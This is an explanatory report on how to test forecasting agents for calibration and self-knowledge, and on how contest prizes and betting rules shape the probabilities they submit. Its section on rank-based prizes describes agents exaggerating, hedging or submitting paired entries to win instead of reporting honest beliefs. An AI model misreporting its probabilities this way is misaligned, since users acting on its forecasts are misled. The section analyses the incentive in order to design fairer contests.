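The numerator is the total actual score minus the total expected score. Because xᵢ is either 0 or 1, the difference for each question, (xᵢ − pᵢ)² − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), simplifies to (xᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ). The denominator is the standard deviation the numerator would have if every probability were correct and the events were independent. With enough forecasts, an agent with correct probabilities gets a z between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. A large positive z indicates overconfidence, and a large negative z indicates underconfidence.

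For B's fifty forecasts of 90%, 1 − 2p is −0.8. B expected 45 of the events to happen and 40 did, so these forecasts add (−5) × (−0.8) = 4 to the numerator. For the fifty forecasts of 10%, 1 − 2p is 0.8. B expected five events and ten happened, which adds another 4 and brings the numerator to 8. Each forecast adds 0.8² × 0.09 = 0.0576 to the sum under the square root, so the sum is 5.76 and the denominator is 2.4. Therefore z = 8/2.4 = 3.3. Chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in a thousand times.

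*Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* applies the test to forecasts of whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments. One method's forecasts for 31 studies in experimental philosophy also had a z of 3.3. All four methods' forecasts for 73 psychology studies had a z above 5.

An agent can pass the test without being calibrated. Suppose it says 70% on fifty questions, of which thirty happen, and 30% on another fifty, of which ten happen. Its forecasts are all ten points too high, so it is overconfident at 70% and underconfident at 30%. These errors cancel, so z is 0. The test can also fail a calibrated agent if one piece of news settles several questions. If B's hundred questions were 25 groups of four that always settled together, the correct denominator would be twice as large and z would be only 1.7.

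### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The z value describes a whole record, but users also want to know which forecasts in it are weak. A tester can ask the agent for a confidence rating with each answer and check whether the right answers have higher ratings than the wrong ones. Suppose an agent gives three right answers, with ratings of 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong ones, with ratings of 70 and 50. The right answer has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, so the agent scores 5/6, or 0.83.

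This fraction, with ties counting as half, equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). To draw the curve, the tester lowers a confidence threshold step by step and plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The AUROC is 1 if every right answer is rated above every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the ratings are unrelated to accuracy. It does not measure calibration, so halving all the ratings would leave it unchanged.

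A tester can compute two AUROCs from the same forecasts, and they are easy to confuse. The first measures how well B distinguishes events that happen from events that don't. If we rank events by B's probability of Yes, this AUROC is 0.80, because B mostly gives higher probabilities to events that happen. The second measures self-knowledge. We treat the outcome B considers likelier as its answer, and rank the answers by B's confidence in them. Eighty of the hundred answers are right, but B is 90% confident in all hundred. Every right answer ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5, and B's confidence doesn't help us tell which answers are wrong.

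Even a high AUROC may not come from the agent's insight into itself. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) asked a small language model for its confidence at each step of 128 simulated household tasks. The AUROC of its confidence against eventual success was 0.740. A baseline that used only the step number scored 0.817, because failed and successful attempts differ in length. A larger model also scored below this baseline, at 0.698 against 0.755. The paper therefore recommends testing confidence at the start of a task, where the step number gives no information. Forecasting contests need a similar baseline, such as one that uses only a question's subject and the time left until settlement.

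Forecasts are rarely just right or wrong, so a tester may prefer to check whether higher confidence goes with better Brier scores. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) did this for seven model versions that forecast football matches and rated their overall confidence. From the lowest confidence group to the highest, the average Brier score improved from 0.620 to 0.423, and the share of matches in which the likeliest outcome occurred rose from 49.8% to 73.1%. (With three possible outcomes, this version of the score sums three squared errors and runs from 0 to 2.)

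These models could have achieved this by rating themselves confident whenever a match had a clear favourite. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% has an expected score of 0.46, and one of 40%, 30% and 30% has 0.66, so the probabilities alone could explain a difference of this size. To find out whether the ratings add any information, a tester would have to compare forecasts with the same expected score but different ratings.

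### Letting the agent skip questions

An agent that knows which of its forecasts are weak should improve its average score by leaving them out. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should reject a case instead of risking an error. If a wrong answer costs $1 and a skipped question costs 20 cents, the agent should skip any question it has more than a 20% chance of getting wrong.

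*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) measures abstention by coverage, the share of questions the agent answers, and selective risk, its error rate on those questions. The tester raises the confidence threshold for answering step by step and plots the selective risk at each level of coverage. The area under this curve summarises the result, and a smaller area is better.

For forecasts, we can replace the error rate with the Brier score. Suppose an agent scores 0.20 on 100 questions and marks 40 of its forecasts as weak. If the marked forecasts score 0.29 and the rest score 0.14, the marks were informative. If the agent had marked 40 at random, both groups would have scored about 0.20.

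Two agents that skip different numbers of questions are hard to compare, since the one that skips more has an easier task. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares a method that has an adjustable threshold with models trained to abstain, which have no such threshold and each answer a fixed share of questions. It adjusts the method's threshold until both answer the same share, then compares their risk.

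An agent can also lower its average error by skipping questions that are hard for everyone. Dropping every coin toss would improve its Brier score, although nobody could have forecast the tosses better. Comparing the agent's forecasts with market prices helps account for this difficulty. If its edge over the market is larger on the questions it keeps than on those it would skip, it has some idea of where its own forecasts are weak.

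Contests can run this test without letting agents skip questions. Each agent would forecast every question and submit a list of the forecasts it would drop first, and the organisers would calculate the curve after the questions settle. A missing forecast would then always be a technical failure, and no agent could protect its place on the leaderboard by answering only easy questions.

### Asking the agent to predict its own result

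Asking an agent what Brier score it expects doesn't show which forecasts it trusts, because if it reports the probability p it believes, the only consistent answer is p(1 − p). It has to expect 0.25 for a 50% forecast on a fair coin, and the same for a 50% forecast on a local election about which it found two stale articles. Rewarding agents for accurately predicting their own scores would also encourage them to forecast 50% on everything, since that guarantees a score of exactly 0.25.

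Predictions about relative performance are more revealing. Suppose the agent thinks that a reporter in the town would know enough to say either 20% or 80%, and that the two are equally likely. The reporter would expect a Brier score of 0.16, so the agent should expect to score 0.09 worse. On the coin toss it should expect no difference. Contest organisers can therefore ask each agent to predict how far it will finish ahead of or behind the market price, or where it will rank among the entrants. They can score the predicted gap by squared error, which an agent minimises by reporting the gap it expects. They should add this score to the ordinary forecast score, so that the agent has less reason to make its forecasts worse but more predictable.

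Most of the evidence on self-prediction comes from tasks other than forecasting. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied whether models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed each model 1,140 Python problems, asked for the probability that it would solve each one, and had it attempt the problems separately. All the models overestimated their success rate, but most did better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the problems they could solve than to those they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

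In the second experiment, models had to act on their estimates. Each model worked through 512 sequences of nine coding contracts and could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. Half of the problems were within its ability, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which problems it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered. The model could see its earlier contracts and results. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and earned roughly nothing.

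Sonnet could earn more just by declining the contracts on which it was least confident, because its confidence already ranked problems better than chance. It did not get better at telling which problems it could solve. All the models' decisions roughly fitted their stated probabilities, so they lost money because those probabilities were too high. The experiment doesn't show that the models knew much about themselves in particular, because for most of them the contracts came only from problems that every model had solved or every model had failed. A model could do well on these by judging which problems are hard in general.

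In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software repairs and gave a new estimate after every action. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models worked, but the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

*rTaste* (2026) covers newer models and a task closer to forecasting. Its agents planned small research experiments and gave probabilities for events in the results. An outside model then forecast the same events after seeing only the underlying paper and the registered plans. This comparison tests whether an agent knows anything about its chances that its written plan doesn't reveal. Although the agents had done their own reading and searching, their Brier scores differed from the outside model's by only 0.006 (95% confidence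 interval −0.021 to 0.009). The average forecast of six outside models had a better Brier score than the agents' own forecasts, at 0.179 against 0.192. GPT-6 Astra and three other models gave probabilities that were too high, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave ones that were too low.

### Ranges around a probability

An agent could express the difference between the coin and the election by giving a range with each forecast. It might say 50% for both but add that a better-informed forecaster would stay between 49% and 51% on the coin and could be from 20% to 80% on the election. Statisticians call this a second-order forecast because it gives probabilities for probabilities.

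A single yes-or-no outcome cannot score the width of such a range. Suppose a contest awards the score S(R, 1) to an agent that reports the range R if the event happens, and S(R, 0) if it doesn't. An agent whose beliefs about the probability average out at m expects

m × S(R, 1) + (1 − m) × S(R, 0).

This expression does not include the width of the agent's beliefs, so an agent that is sure of 50% and one that hesitates between 20% and 80% expect the same score from any report. Any range that is best for one is also best for the other, so the score cannot give both of them a reason to report their true widths.

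Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, studied the scores that developers use to train models to give such ranges. Some scores push the model towards ranges that are too narrow, and others, which add a penalty for narrowness, push it towards ranges that are too wide. They conclude that no score seems to reward honest ranges the way proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities. Part of their theorem looks too strong as stated, because it would also rule out applying the Brier score to the average of the range, which is proper but ignores the width. Their conclusion about widths doesn't depend on this part.

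According to Bengs and colleagues, the difficulty is that a range is a statement about a probability, but the tester only observes an event. Repeated outcomes with the same probability would help. Suppose two agents forecast two tosses of a coin that may be bent, and both give heads a 50% chance on a single toss. The first is sure the coin is fair, so it gives two heads a 25% chance. The second thinks the coin is equally likely to land heads 20% or 80% of the time, so it gives two heads a chance of ½ × 0.04 + ½ × 0.64 = 34%. Each agent gets its best expected Brier score by reporting its own figure for two heads, and the difference of 0.09 between the figures is the variance of the second agent's beliefs about the coin's probability of heads.

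*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains models on pairs of independent outcomes from the same situation and lets them see one outcome while predicting the other. For example, an agent that knows a coin is fair still predicts a 50% chance of heads after seeing one head. An uncertain agent that gave one head a 50% chance and two heads in a row a 34% chance moves to 0.34/0.50 = 68%. The size of this change measures how much the agent didn't know about the coin. The method worked on ambiguous images, artificial language and navigation, where a computer can supply both outcomes.

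Elections and court cases happen only once, so a contest can't check a probability against repeated outcomes and needs a substitute. Organisers could ask the agent for an 80% range for what the market price will be a week before settlement. They can observe that price, and it should fall inside the agent's ranges 80% of the time. This would test whether the agent can foresee how news will change traders' minds, which is related to knowing its own ignorance but isn't the same. Contests can also ask about quantities, because one observed number is enough to score a range. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page describes a benchmark with 392 numeric questions and 1,515 yes-or-no ones.

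A tester can at least check whether wider ranges go with worse forecasts. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a calibrator that puts a spread of possible probabilities around a model's forecast. Forecasts with a wider spread had worse Brier scores. The confidence that models stated in words was only noisily related to forecast quality, unlike in *LLM-SoccerArena*, and disagreement between repeated forecasts was a better indicator than stated confidence but a worse one than the calibrator's spread. The link between spread and score may be partly automatic, because the paper measures spread by the variance of a Beta distribution, m(1 − m)/(n + 1), where m is the mean and n measures concentration. For the same n, a forecast near 50% has both a larger variance and a worse expected score than one near 0% or 100%.

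### Do agents ask what they may be missing?

Testers can also read what agents write about their doubts. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) presents BTF-2, a FutureSearch backtest with 1,417 yes-or-no questions from October to December 2025. Agents research the questions in a frozen archive of web pages. About 27% of the events happened. The researchers compared commercial models with a forecaster that FutureSearch had built.

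A paper that tested four commercial agents describes calibration as reflecting how well a forecaster knows the limits of its knowledge, but one of the paper's own results shows that this interpretation can mislead. Grok 4.20 had the lowest calibration error of the four, 0.003, but also the worst Brier score, 0.165. Its discrimination was only 0.039, compared with 0.073 for Claude Opus 4.6.

For the analysis of doubts, Gemini 3.1 Pro read the written rationale for each forecast and ranked ten habits of good human forecasters by how prominent they were. Three of the habits concern what a forecaster may be missing. One is the pre-mortem, in which forecasters imagine that their forecast has failed and ask why. Another is considering how someone with other assumptions would read the evidence. The third is looking for wildcards, unlikely events that would upset the forecast. The last three columns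 of the table show how often each of these three habits ranked among the top three in a rationale.

| Agent | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Pre-mortem | Other views | Wildcards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's forecaster | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.081 | 37.8% | 20.3% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.075 | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
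| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | 0.010 | 0.056 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Average of four runs (two by Claude) | 0.125 | 0.007 | 0.081 | – | – | – |

Schwarz (2026), in *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness*, adds up the figures for the three habits and reports that FutureSearch's forecaster focuses on them 61% of the time, compared with 15% for Claude, 9% for GPT-5.4 and 7% for Gemini. These sums count a rationale twice if two of the habits are in its top three, so the share of the FutureSearch forecaster's rationales with at least one of the habits in their top three could be anywhere from 38% to 61%.

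The format of the rationales probably explains part of the gap. FutureSearch's forecaster follows a template with sections for the strongest arguments for Yes and for No, while the other agents had to write only a brief rationale. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that the template likely influenced the rankings, and Schwarz says the company doesn't know whether the habits cause better forecasts. The count also doesn't measure whether agents express more doubt about the forecasts that turn out badly, which matters most for self-knowledge, so an agent could score well by adding the same pre-mortem to every forecast.

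In one case study, agents forecast whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a new national strike lasting at least a week. Claude gave this a 72% chance, relying on the union president's statement that there would be "no going back" in the next phase. Claude had also noted a reason for doubt, that the union would meet again before deciding, but left it out of its final reasoning. No such strike took place, and FutureSearch's forecaster had given it a 30% chance.

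Claude's second run gave 75%, so comparing the two runs would not have exposed the mistake. The researchers also ran Claude eight times on each of 200 questions that an earlier model had found difficult. On 125 questions, all eight forecasts were on the same side of 50%, and on 89 of those it was the wrong side. Choosing hard questions makes this result look worse than it would in an ordinary contest, and some of the outcomes were probably real surprises. Still, agreement between an agent's own runs is weak evidence that its forecast is right.

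### Calibration added from outside

FutureSearch's forecaster averages several runs, uses forecasts on related questions and adjusts its probabilities using past calibration curves. This adjustment appears to matter. In the table, a plain average of four runs by commercial agents (two by Claude, one by Gemini and one by GPT-5.4) has the same discrimination as the forecaster, 0.081, so nearly all of the forecaster's lead over that average comes from its lower calibration error. Liptay and colleagues do not report how much each component contributes, and they caution that the forecaster may be overfitted to these questions.

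Critics can object that such calibration is no evidence of what the model knows. If a developer replaces B's 90% with 80% and its 10% with 20%, B becomes forecaster C and its z falls from 3.3 to 0. The model is as overconfident as before, and the knowledge of its errors is in the developer's correction table. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), such corrections can outperform training a model specifically to forecast.

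The usual reply is that people use the whole system, so which part makes its forecasts reliable doesn't matter to them. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) describes another forecaster, AIA, as a combination of search, aggregation and calibration, and someone who buys AIA's forecasts is buying the result of all three. A human forecaster who learns from past scores to make less confident predictions is also applying a correction, and we would normally count that as self-knowledge. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did something similar when it accepted fewer new contracts after seeing its failed ones.

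The reply holds for forecasts similar to those used to build the correction table. Suppose the table comes from political questions, where events that B gave a 90% chance happened 80% of the time, and a user asks about football, where such events happen 60% of the time. The system will correct B's 90% to 80%, which is still twenty points too high. An agent that knew it was weak on football could warn the user, but the correction table gives no such warning because it uses only the stated probability. A new version of the model may also make the table out of date.

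Ranking tests are harder to pass with a correction table, because relabelling the confidence ratings without changing their order leaves the AUROC unchanged. Other outside components can still improve the ranking, as when a step counter beat the model's own confidence on the household tasks. To find out what the model contributes, testers have to score its forecasts and confidence ratings before and after the corrections, including on subjects the corrections never covered. Outsiders can't do this for FutureSearch's current commercial system, because its internals are private.

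## Do prizes reward honest probabilities?

Every test of calibration or self-knowledge described so far relies on the agent submitting the probabilities it believes. A proper score gives the agent a reason to do so as long as its reward rises in proportion to the score, but many contests reward rank instead.

Suppose ten agents forecast one event, and all of them correctly believe that its probability is 70%. The agent with the best Brier score wins the whole prize, and agents that tie share it. If all ten say 70%, each gets a tenth. Suppose one agent says 71% instead. It wins the whole prize if the event happens, scoring 0.0841 against 0.09 for the other nine, and gets nothing otherwise. Its expected share of the prize rises from 10% to 70%, while its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001.

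The others can respond by saying 72%, then 73%, and so on up to 100%. But if all ten say 100%, each expects only 7% of the prize, and an agent that switched to 0% would expect 30%. Once seven say 100% and three say 0%, each again expects 10% of the prize, and no agent can gain by switching. The ten forecasts still average 70%, but no single forecast is useful.

In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) found that forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 100%. Well-calibrated forecasters can therefore appear overconfident, and so can a decision maker who takes their numbers at face value. A decision maker who corrects for the exaggeration can still be well calibrated.

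Some contestants deliberately submit the forecasts most likely to win a prize, even if these differ from the probabilities they believe. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball games. Landgraf modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five, the places that won prizes.

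### More questions, more entrants and more entries

In the ten-agent example, a long contest doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, because an agent can report 71% on a single question, match its rivals on all the others, and still win with probability 0.7. Real entrants seldom tie, so a real agent must exaggerate more to overtake anyone, and whether that improves its chance of winning depends on how many rivals it has.

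Exaggerating makes an agent's score worse on average but more variable. Suppose final scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and exaggerating raises an agent's standard deviation to 1.3 but makes its average score 0.2 worse. Against one equally good rival, exaggerating lowers the agent's chance of winning from 50% to 45%. In a large field, where winning might take a score 2.5 better than average, it raises the chance from 0.6% to 1.9%.

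Luck can favour erratic forecasters even when nobody exaggerates on purpose. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 entrants, whose typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the very best never won. A contest on 100 fair coin tosses shows why. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and scores exactly 0.25, where lower is better. An entrant that says 40% or 60% at random averages 0.26 but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Against a hundred such entrants, the perfect forecaster will almost never come first.

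The result depends on how accurate the entrants are. When Aldous gave them errors of 15 to 45 points, the most accurate ones became the most likely to win, though by less than one might expect. Aldous also assumed that entrants' errors are independent. Bots that run on the same few language models probably share many of their errors, which would leave less room for lucky outliers.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by hedging, which means moving its forecasts towards those of its rivals. Suppose an agent knows that each of ten events has a 90% chance of happening, and its only rival forecasts 50% for all of them. If the agent forecasts 90%, it wins when at least eight events happen and ties when seven do, so its expected share of the prize is 96%. If it forecasts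 70%, it wins when at least seven happen and ties when six do, so its expected share rises to 99%.

Monroe and colleagues prove that in contests of this kind the incentive to hedge never disappears, however many questions there are. But it becomes very small as questions are added. With 32 such questions, the honest agent wins about 99.9% of the time, so hedging can barely improve its chance of winning.

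They also found a case in which ranking entrants rewards something close to honesty. Two entrants of similar skill, each unsure what the other will report, do best by reporting probabilities close to what they believe. The researchers expect exaggeration to return in a larger group of good forecasters, because each entrant must then beat the best score among all the others.

A developer with several entries can do better still. In the ten-agent example, a developer with two agents could have one say 71% and the other 69%. One of them is certain to have the best score, so the developer wins the whole prize whatever happens. (The section on gaming covers rules against multiple accounts.)

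### Drawing lots for the prize

The simplest remedy is to pay every entrant according to its score. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), Kilgour and Gerchak proposed a version for competitors that pays each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. An entrant can't influence the others' average, so it still does best by reporting its honest probabilities. But Witkowski and colleagues point out that a single large prize gives organisers more publicity than many small payments and is cheaper to administer.

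They therefore keep the single prize and award it by lottery. With n entrants and one question, entrant i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average R of the other entrants)

where R is 1 minus an entrant's Brier score on the question, so higher is better. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which goes up or down with relative performance. The adjustments cancel across entrants, so the probabilities always add up to 1.

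Honesty is optimal because an entrant's chance of winning rises linearly with its own score. In the ten-agent example, reporting 71% instead of 70% now lowers the chance of winning from 10% to 9.999%, and reporting 100% lowers it to 9.1%. Some randomness is unavoidable because a contest has finitely many possible outcomes but infinitely many possible forecasts. Under any rule without randomness, some different forecasts must win in exactly the same cases, so an entrant who believes one of them loses nothing by reporting another.

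Organisers can extend the lottery to many questions in two ways. They can pick one question at random and hold the lottery on that. This keeps entrants honest even if the questions are related, but with n entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, which is 2% with 100 entrants. Alternatively, they can hold a separate lottery on every question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the most accurate entrant's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of questions grows.

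The second version keeps entrants honest only if news about one question wouldn't change their beliefs about another. Suppose twenty questions depend on the same election. An agent might expect to be far ahead if the government wins and level with its rivals if the opposition wins. Winning one more lottery would matter only if the opposition won, so the agent would do best to overstate the opposition's chances. Organisers can still publish outcomes during the contest if they wait until after the last forecast to draw the lotteries.

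The lotteries also add a lot of noise. With 100 entrants and 300 questions, an average entrant wins three lotteries, give or take about 1.7. An agent whose Brier score is 0.02 better than everyone else's can expect to win only 0.06 more lotteries than each rival. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for how many questions are enough to pick a nearly optimal forecaster. For 100 entrants, a tolerance of 0.1 in the average score and 95% reliability, the formulas require about 1,500 questions if the top score wins and everyone is honest, and about 440,000 for the lotteries. These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer questions may be enough in practice, but the number required grows much faster with the number of entrants under the lotteries.

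As a compromise, Frongillo and colleagues propose drawing a single winner at the end, with odds that rise smoothly with total score. A small change in one forecast changes the odds only slightly, so entrants have no reason to report probabilities far from their beliefs. The number of questions needed grows about as slowly as it does when the top score wins.

### How Metaculus scores its bots and pays them

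Metaculus ranks bots by peer score. On each question, it subtracts the other entrants' average log score from the bot's own and multiplies the difference by 100. If a bot forecasts 70% and all the others forecast 60%, it gets +15.4 if the event happens and −28.8 if it doesn't. Metaculus notes that the scores on a question add up to zero. The peer score thus has the same structure as Kilgour and Gerchak's payments, and honest forecasts would be a bot's best strategy if only its expected total mattered.

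Peer scores normally average a forecaster's performance over the whole time a question is open. In the bot tournaments, Metaculus uses a "spot" version, which counts only the forecast standing when the question closes. Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of these scores, so a bot misses out on points if it skips questions on which it would have beaten the others.

Metaculus splits the prize pool among many entrants. It counted 29 prize winners among the 39 developers who answered its survey on the fall 2025 tournament. Under the rule it introduced in 2024, entrants with a negative total score get nothing, and the rest share the money in proportion to the squares of their totals, so a bot with 2,000 points gets four times as much as one with 1,000. Metaculus did not restate this rule when it announced the summer 2026 tournament, so it may have changed.

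Metaculus wrote the 2024 rule for tournaments in general, so it should also apply to the Metaculus Cup. The fall 2026 Cup has a $5,000 prize pool, and Metaculus will add $2,500 if the community's combined forecast beats a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras. The bonus gives entrants a shared interest in accuracy, though one person can usually do little to change the combined forecast.

Squaring the totals rewards risk. A bot that is certain to get 1,000 points has a square of 1,000,000, while one with equal chances of 500 and 1,500 has an average square of 1,250,000. How far a bot should exaggerate depends on how many points it expects from other questions. Suppose its honest probability on a question is 70%, the other bots forecast 60%, and its prize will be a small part of the pool. Its most profitable forecast is about 70.3% if it expects 3,000 points from the other questions, about 71% if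 it expects 1,000, and about 81% if it expects only 200. The rule therefore barely distorts the forecasts of strong bots, but it gives weak ones a considerable incentive to gamble.

The distortion pushes a bot's forecast away from the other entrants' forecasts, which is not always towards 0 or 100%. If the others said 80%, the bot that expects 1,000 points would do best to say about 69%, which could make its probabilities look underconfident.

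Landgraf's contest involved statistical models of basketball, so it does not show that developers of forecasting agents tune for variance. The practices that Metaculus reported after its spring 2025 tournament suggest the opposite. Its survey of bot makers listed combining several forecasts, which makes scores less variable, as a best practice. The winning bot combined five final predictions from three models, and its developer checked it against the community's forecasts on about 35 questions at a time. A developer who wanted to gamble would have kept the predictions separate and looked for places to disagree with the community. Other entrants may still have exaggerated their forecasts, especially low-ranked ones.

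### What a leaderboard can tell users

A high rank may reflect boldness, luck or the number of questions answered, as well as accuracy. In the spring 2025 tournament, the bots in 22nd and 24th place had average scores that would have put them in the top five, but they had answered too few questions. Metaculus ranks bots by total score because a high average over a few questions may be luck. Organisers should therefore calculate calibration from all of an agent's forecasts, and users shouldn't infer it from the agent's rank.

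Even a full calibration record describes only the probabilities an agent submitted. Forecaster B from the earlier example gave 90% to events that happened 80% of the time. B may have believed 90%, or it may have believed 80% and exaggerated to win. The reliability diagram would be the same in both cases, and so would the correction for someone using B's contest forecasts. But if B gives its honest 80% outside the contest, a user who corrects for overconfidence will make the forecast worse.

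Testers could separate the two explanations by asking the same agent the same questions with no prize at stake. They could also check whether its forecasts change with its rank, since an agent that exaggerates to win should take more risks when it is behind. Monroe and colleagues suggest that organisers reveal less of the leaderboard during a contest, so that entrants don't know when to gamble or hedge.

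A rank contest may still be a good way to find a strong forecaster. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that, with enough questions, the top score usually goes to one of the best entrants even if everyone misreports. An organiser who only wants to choose an agent could therefore accept some misreporting, but anyone who intends to act on the agent's probabilities would first have to find out how much the prize had distorted them.

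## Does betting real money reveal what an agent believes?

In a prediction market, an agent's earnings depend on its own bets and the prices it pays, so it doesn't have to exaggerate to beat a crowded field. The idea that bets reveal beliefs is much older than these markets. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a betting benchmark for language models, traces it to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who interpreted degrees of belief through betting behaviour. An agent that pays 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens presumably thinks the event is more than 60% likely. But we can't tell from the purchase alone whether it thinks the probability is 61% or 95%. To find out, we would have to know how it decides how much to stake.

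### The Kelly rule and the log score

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake if you want your wealth to grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. Take a contract that costs b dollars and pays $1 if the event happens. An agent that believes the probability is p, where p is above b, should stake this fraction of its wealth:

f = (p − b) / (1 − b)

If the event happens, the agent's wealth is multiplied by 1 − f + f/b, which simplifies to p/b. If it doesn't, the agent keeps 1 − f of its wealth, which simplifies to (1 − p)/(1 − b). When p is below b, the agent bets on No instead, and *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that the two factors stay the same.

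The agent's log wealth therefore changes by ln p − ln b if the event happens and by ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − b) if it doesn't. In both cases, the change equals the agent's log score minus the market price's, so the account balance tracks the agent's cumulative lead over the market. Because the log score is proper, an agent that wants its log wealth to grow does best by betting according to the probability it believes.

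Suppose the price is 60 cents and the true probability is 70%. An agent that believes 70% stakes 25% of its wealth on Yes, and its log wealth grows on average by

0.7 × ln(0.70/0.60) + 0.3 × ln(0.30/0.40) = 0.022

per bet. An agent that believes 85% also bets on Yes, but it stakes 62.5% of its wealth, and its log wealth shrinks by 0.050 per bet. After a hundred such bets, of which seventy succeed, the first agent has turned $10,000 into about $87,000 and the second has about $65 left. The second agent was right that Yes was underpriced, and lost almost everything because it was overconfident about how much.

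Growth still isn't a test of calibration, because an agent makes money in the long run if its belief is closer to the true probability than the market price is. Grady and colleagues write the expected growth as the price's distance from the true probability minus the belief's distance from it, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example, any belief between 60% and about 79% is close enough, so an agent could be overconfident by eight points and still make money.

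An agent can also beat the market on the Brier score and still go broke. Forecaster D, which always said 99% or 1%, beat a constant 50% on the Brier score but not on the log score. If every price were 50 cents, D would stake 98% of its wealth on each bet, and its log wealth would fall by an average of 0.24 each time.

If two Kelly bettors face the same prices, the ratio of their wealth depends only on the probabilities they gave to what happened, because the prices cancel out. Bayes' rule weighs two hypotheses in the same way. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) proposes comparing forecasting models by their betting balances, which carry over from one game to the next.

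### The same stake can come from different beliefs

Many bettors stake only part of the Kelly amount to reduce their risk. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that an agent staking a share λ of the Kelly amount bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor with the belief

λp + (1 − λ)b,

which is a mixture of the agent's own belief and the price. If the overconfident agent in the example staked 40% of its Kelly amount, it would act on 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.70. It would stake 25% of its wealth, just like the agent that believes 70%, and its account would grow as fast.

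An observer who sees only the stakes therefore can't tell whether an agent puts the probability at 70%, or puts it at 85% but bets less because it doesn't fully trust that estimate. The second agent may have self-knowledge that the first one doesn't need. To tell them apart, a tester has to ask for the probability and record the stake.

Other staking rules hide overconfidence or even reward it. If both agents bet a flat $100 on Yes at 60 cents, each makes $16.67 per bet on average. An agent that put the probability of Yes at 61% or 99% would make the same amount, because with a flat stake the bet depends only on whether the agent's probability is above or below the price.

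Now suppose each agent buys contracts in proportion to its disagreement with the price. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, show how the profit from such bets relates to accuracy. If an agent buys 2(p − b) contracts and the outcome x is 1 or 0, its profit before costs is

2(p − b)(x − b) = [(b − x)² − (p − x)²] + (p − b)².

The part in square brackets is the agent's edge over the market on that question. The last term is the agent's squared disagreement with the price, which can't be negative. An agent with a positive expected edge therefore expects a profit if trading costs are small enough. An agent with a negative edge can also profit if it disagrees with the price strongly enough and bets in the right direction.

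That happens in the example, where the agent that believes 85% has an expected edge of −0.0125 because its forecast is further from 70% than the price is. Adding its squared disagreement of 0.0625 gives an expected profit of 0.05. The agent that believes 70% has an expected edge of 0.01 and a squared disagreement of 0.01, so its expected profit is 0.02. The table multiplies these bets by 100.

| Staking rule | What it measures | Believes 70% | Believes 85% |
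|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Average change in log wealth | +0.022 | −0.050 |
| Kelly, but at most 15% of wealth | Average change in log wealth | +0.018 | +0.018 |
| Flat $100 | Expected profit | $16.67 | $16.67 |
| Two contracts per percentage point of disagreement | Expected profit | $2 | $5 |

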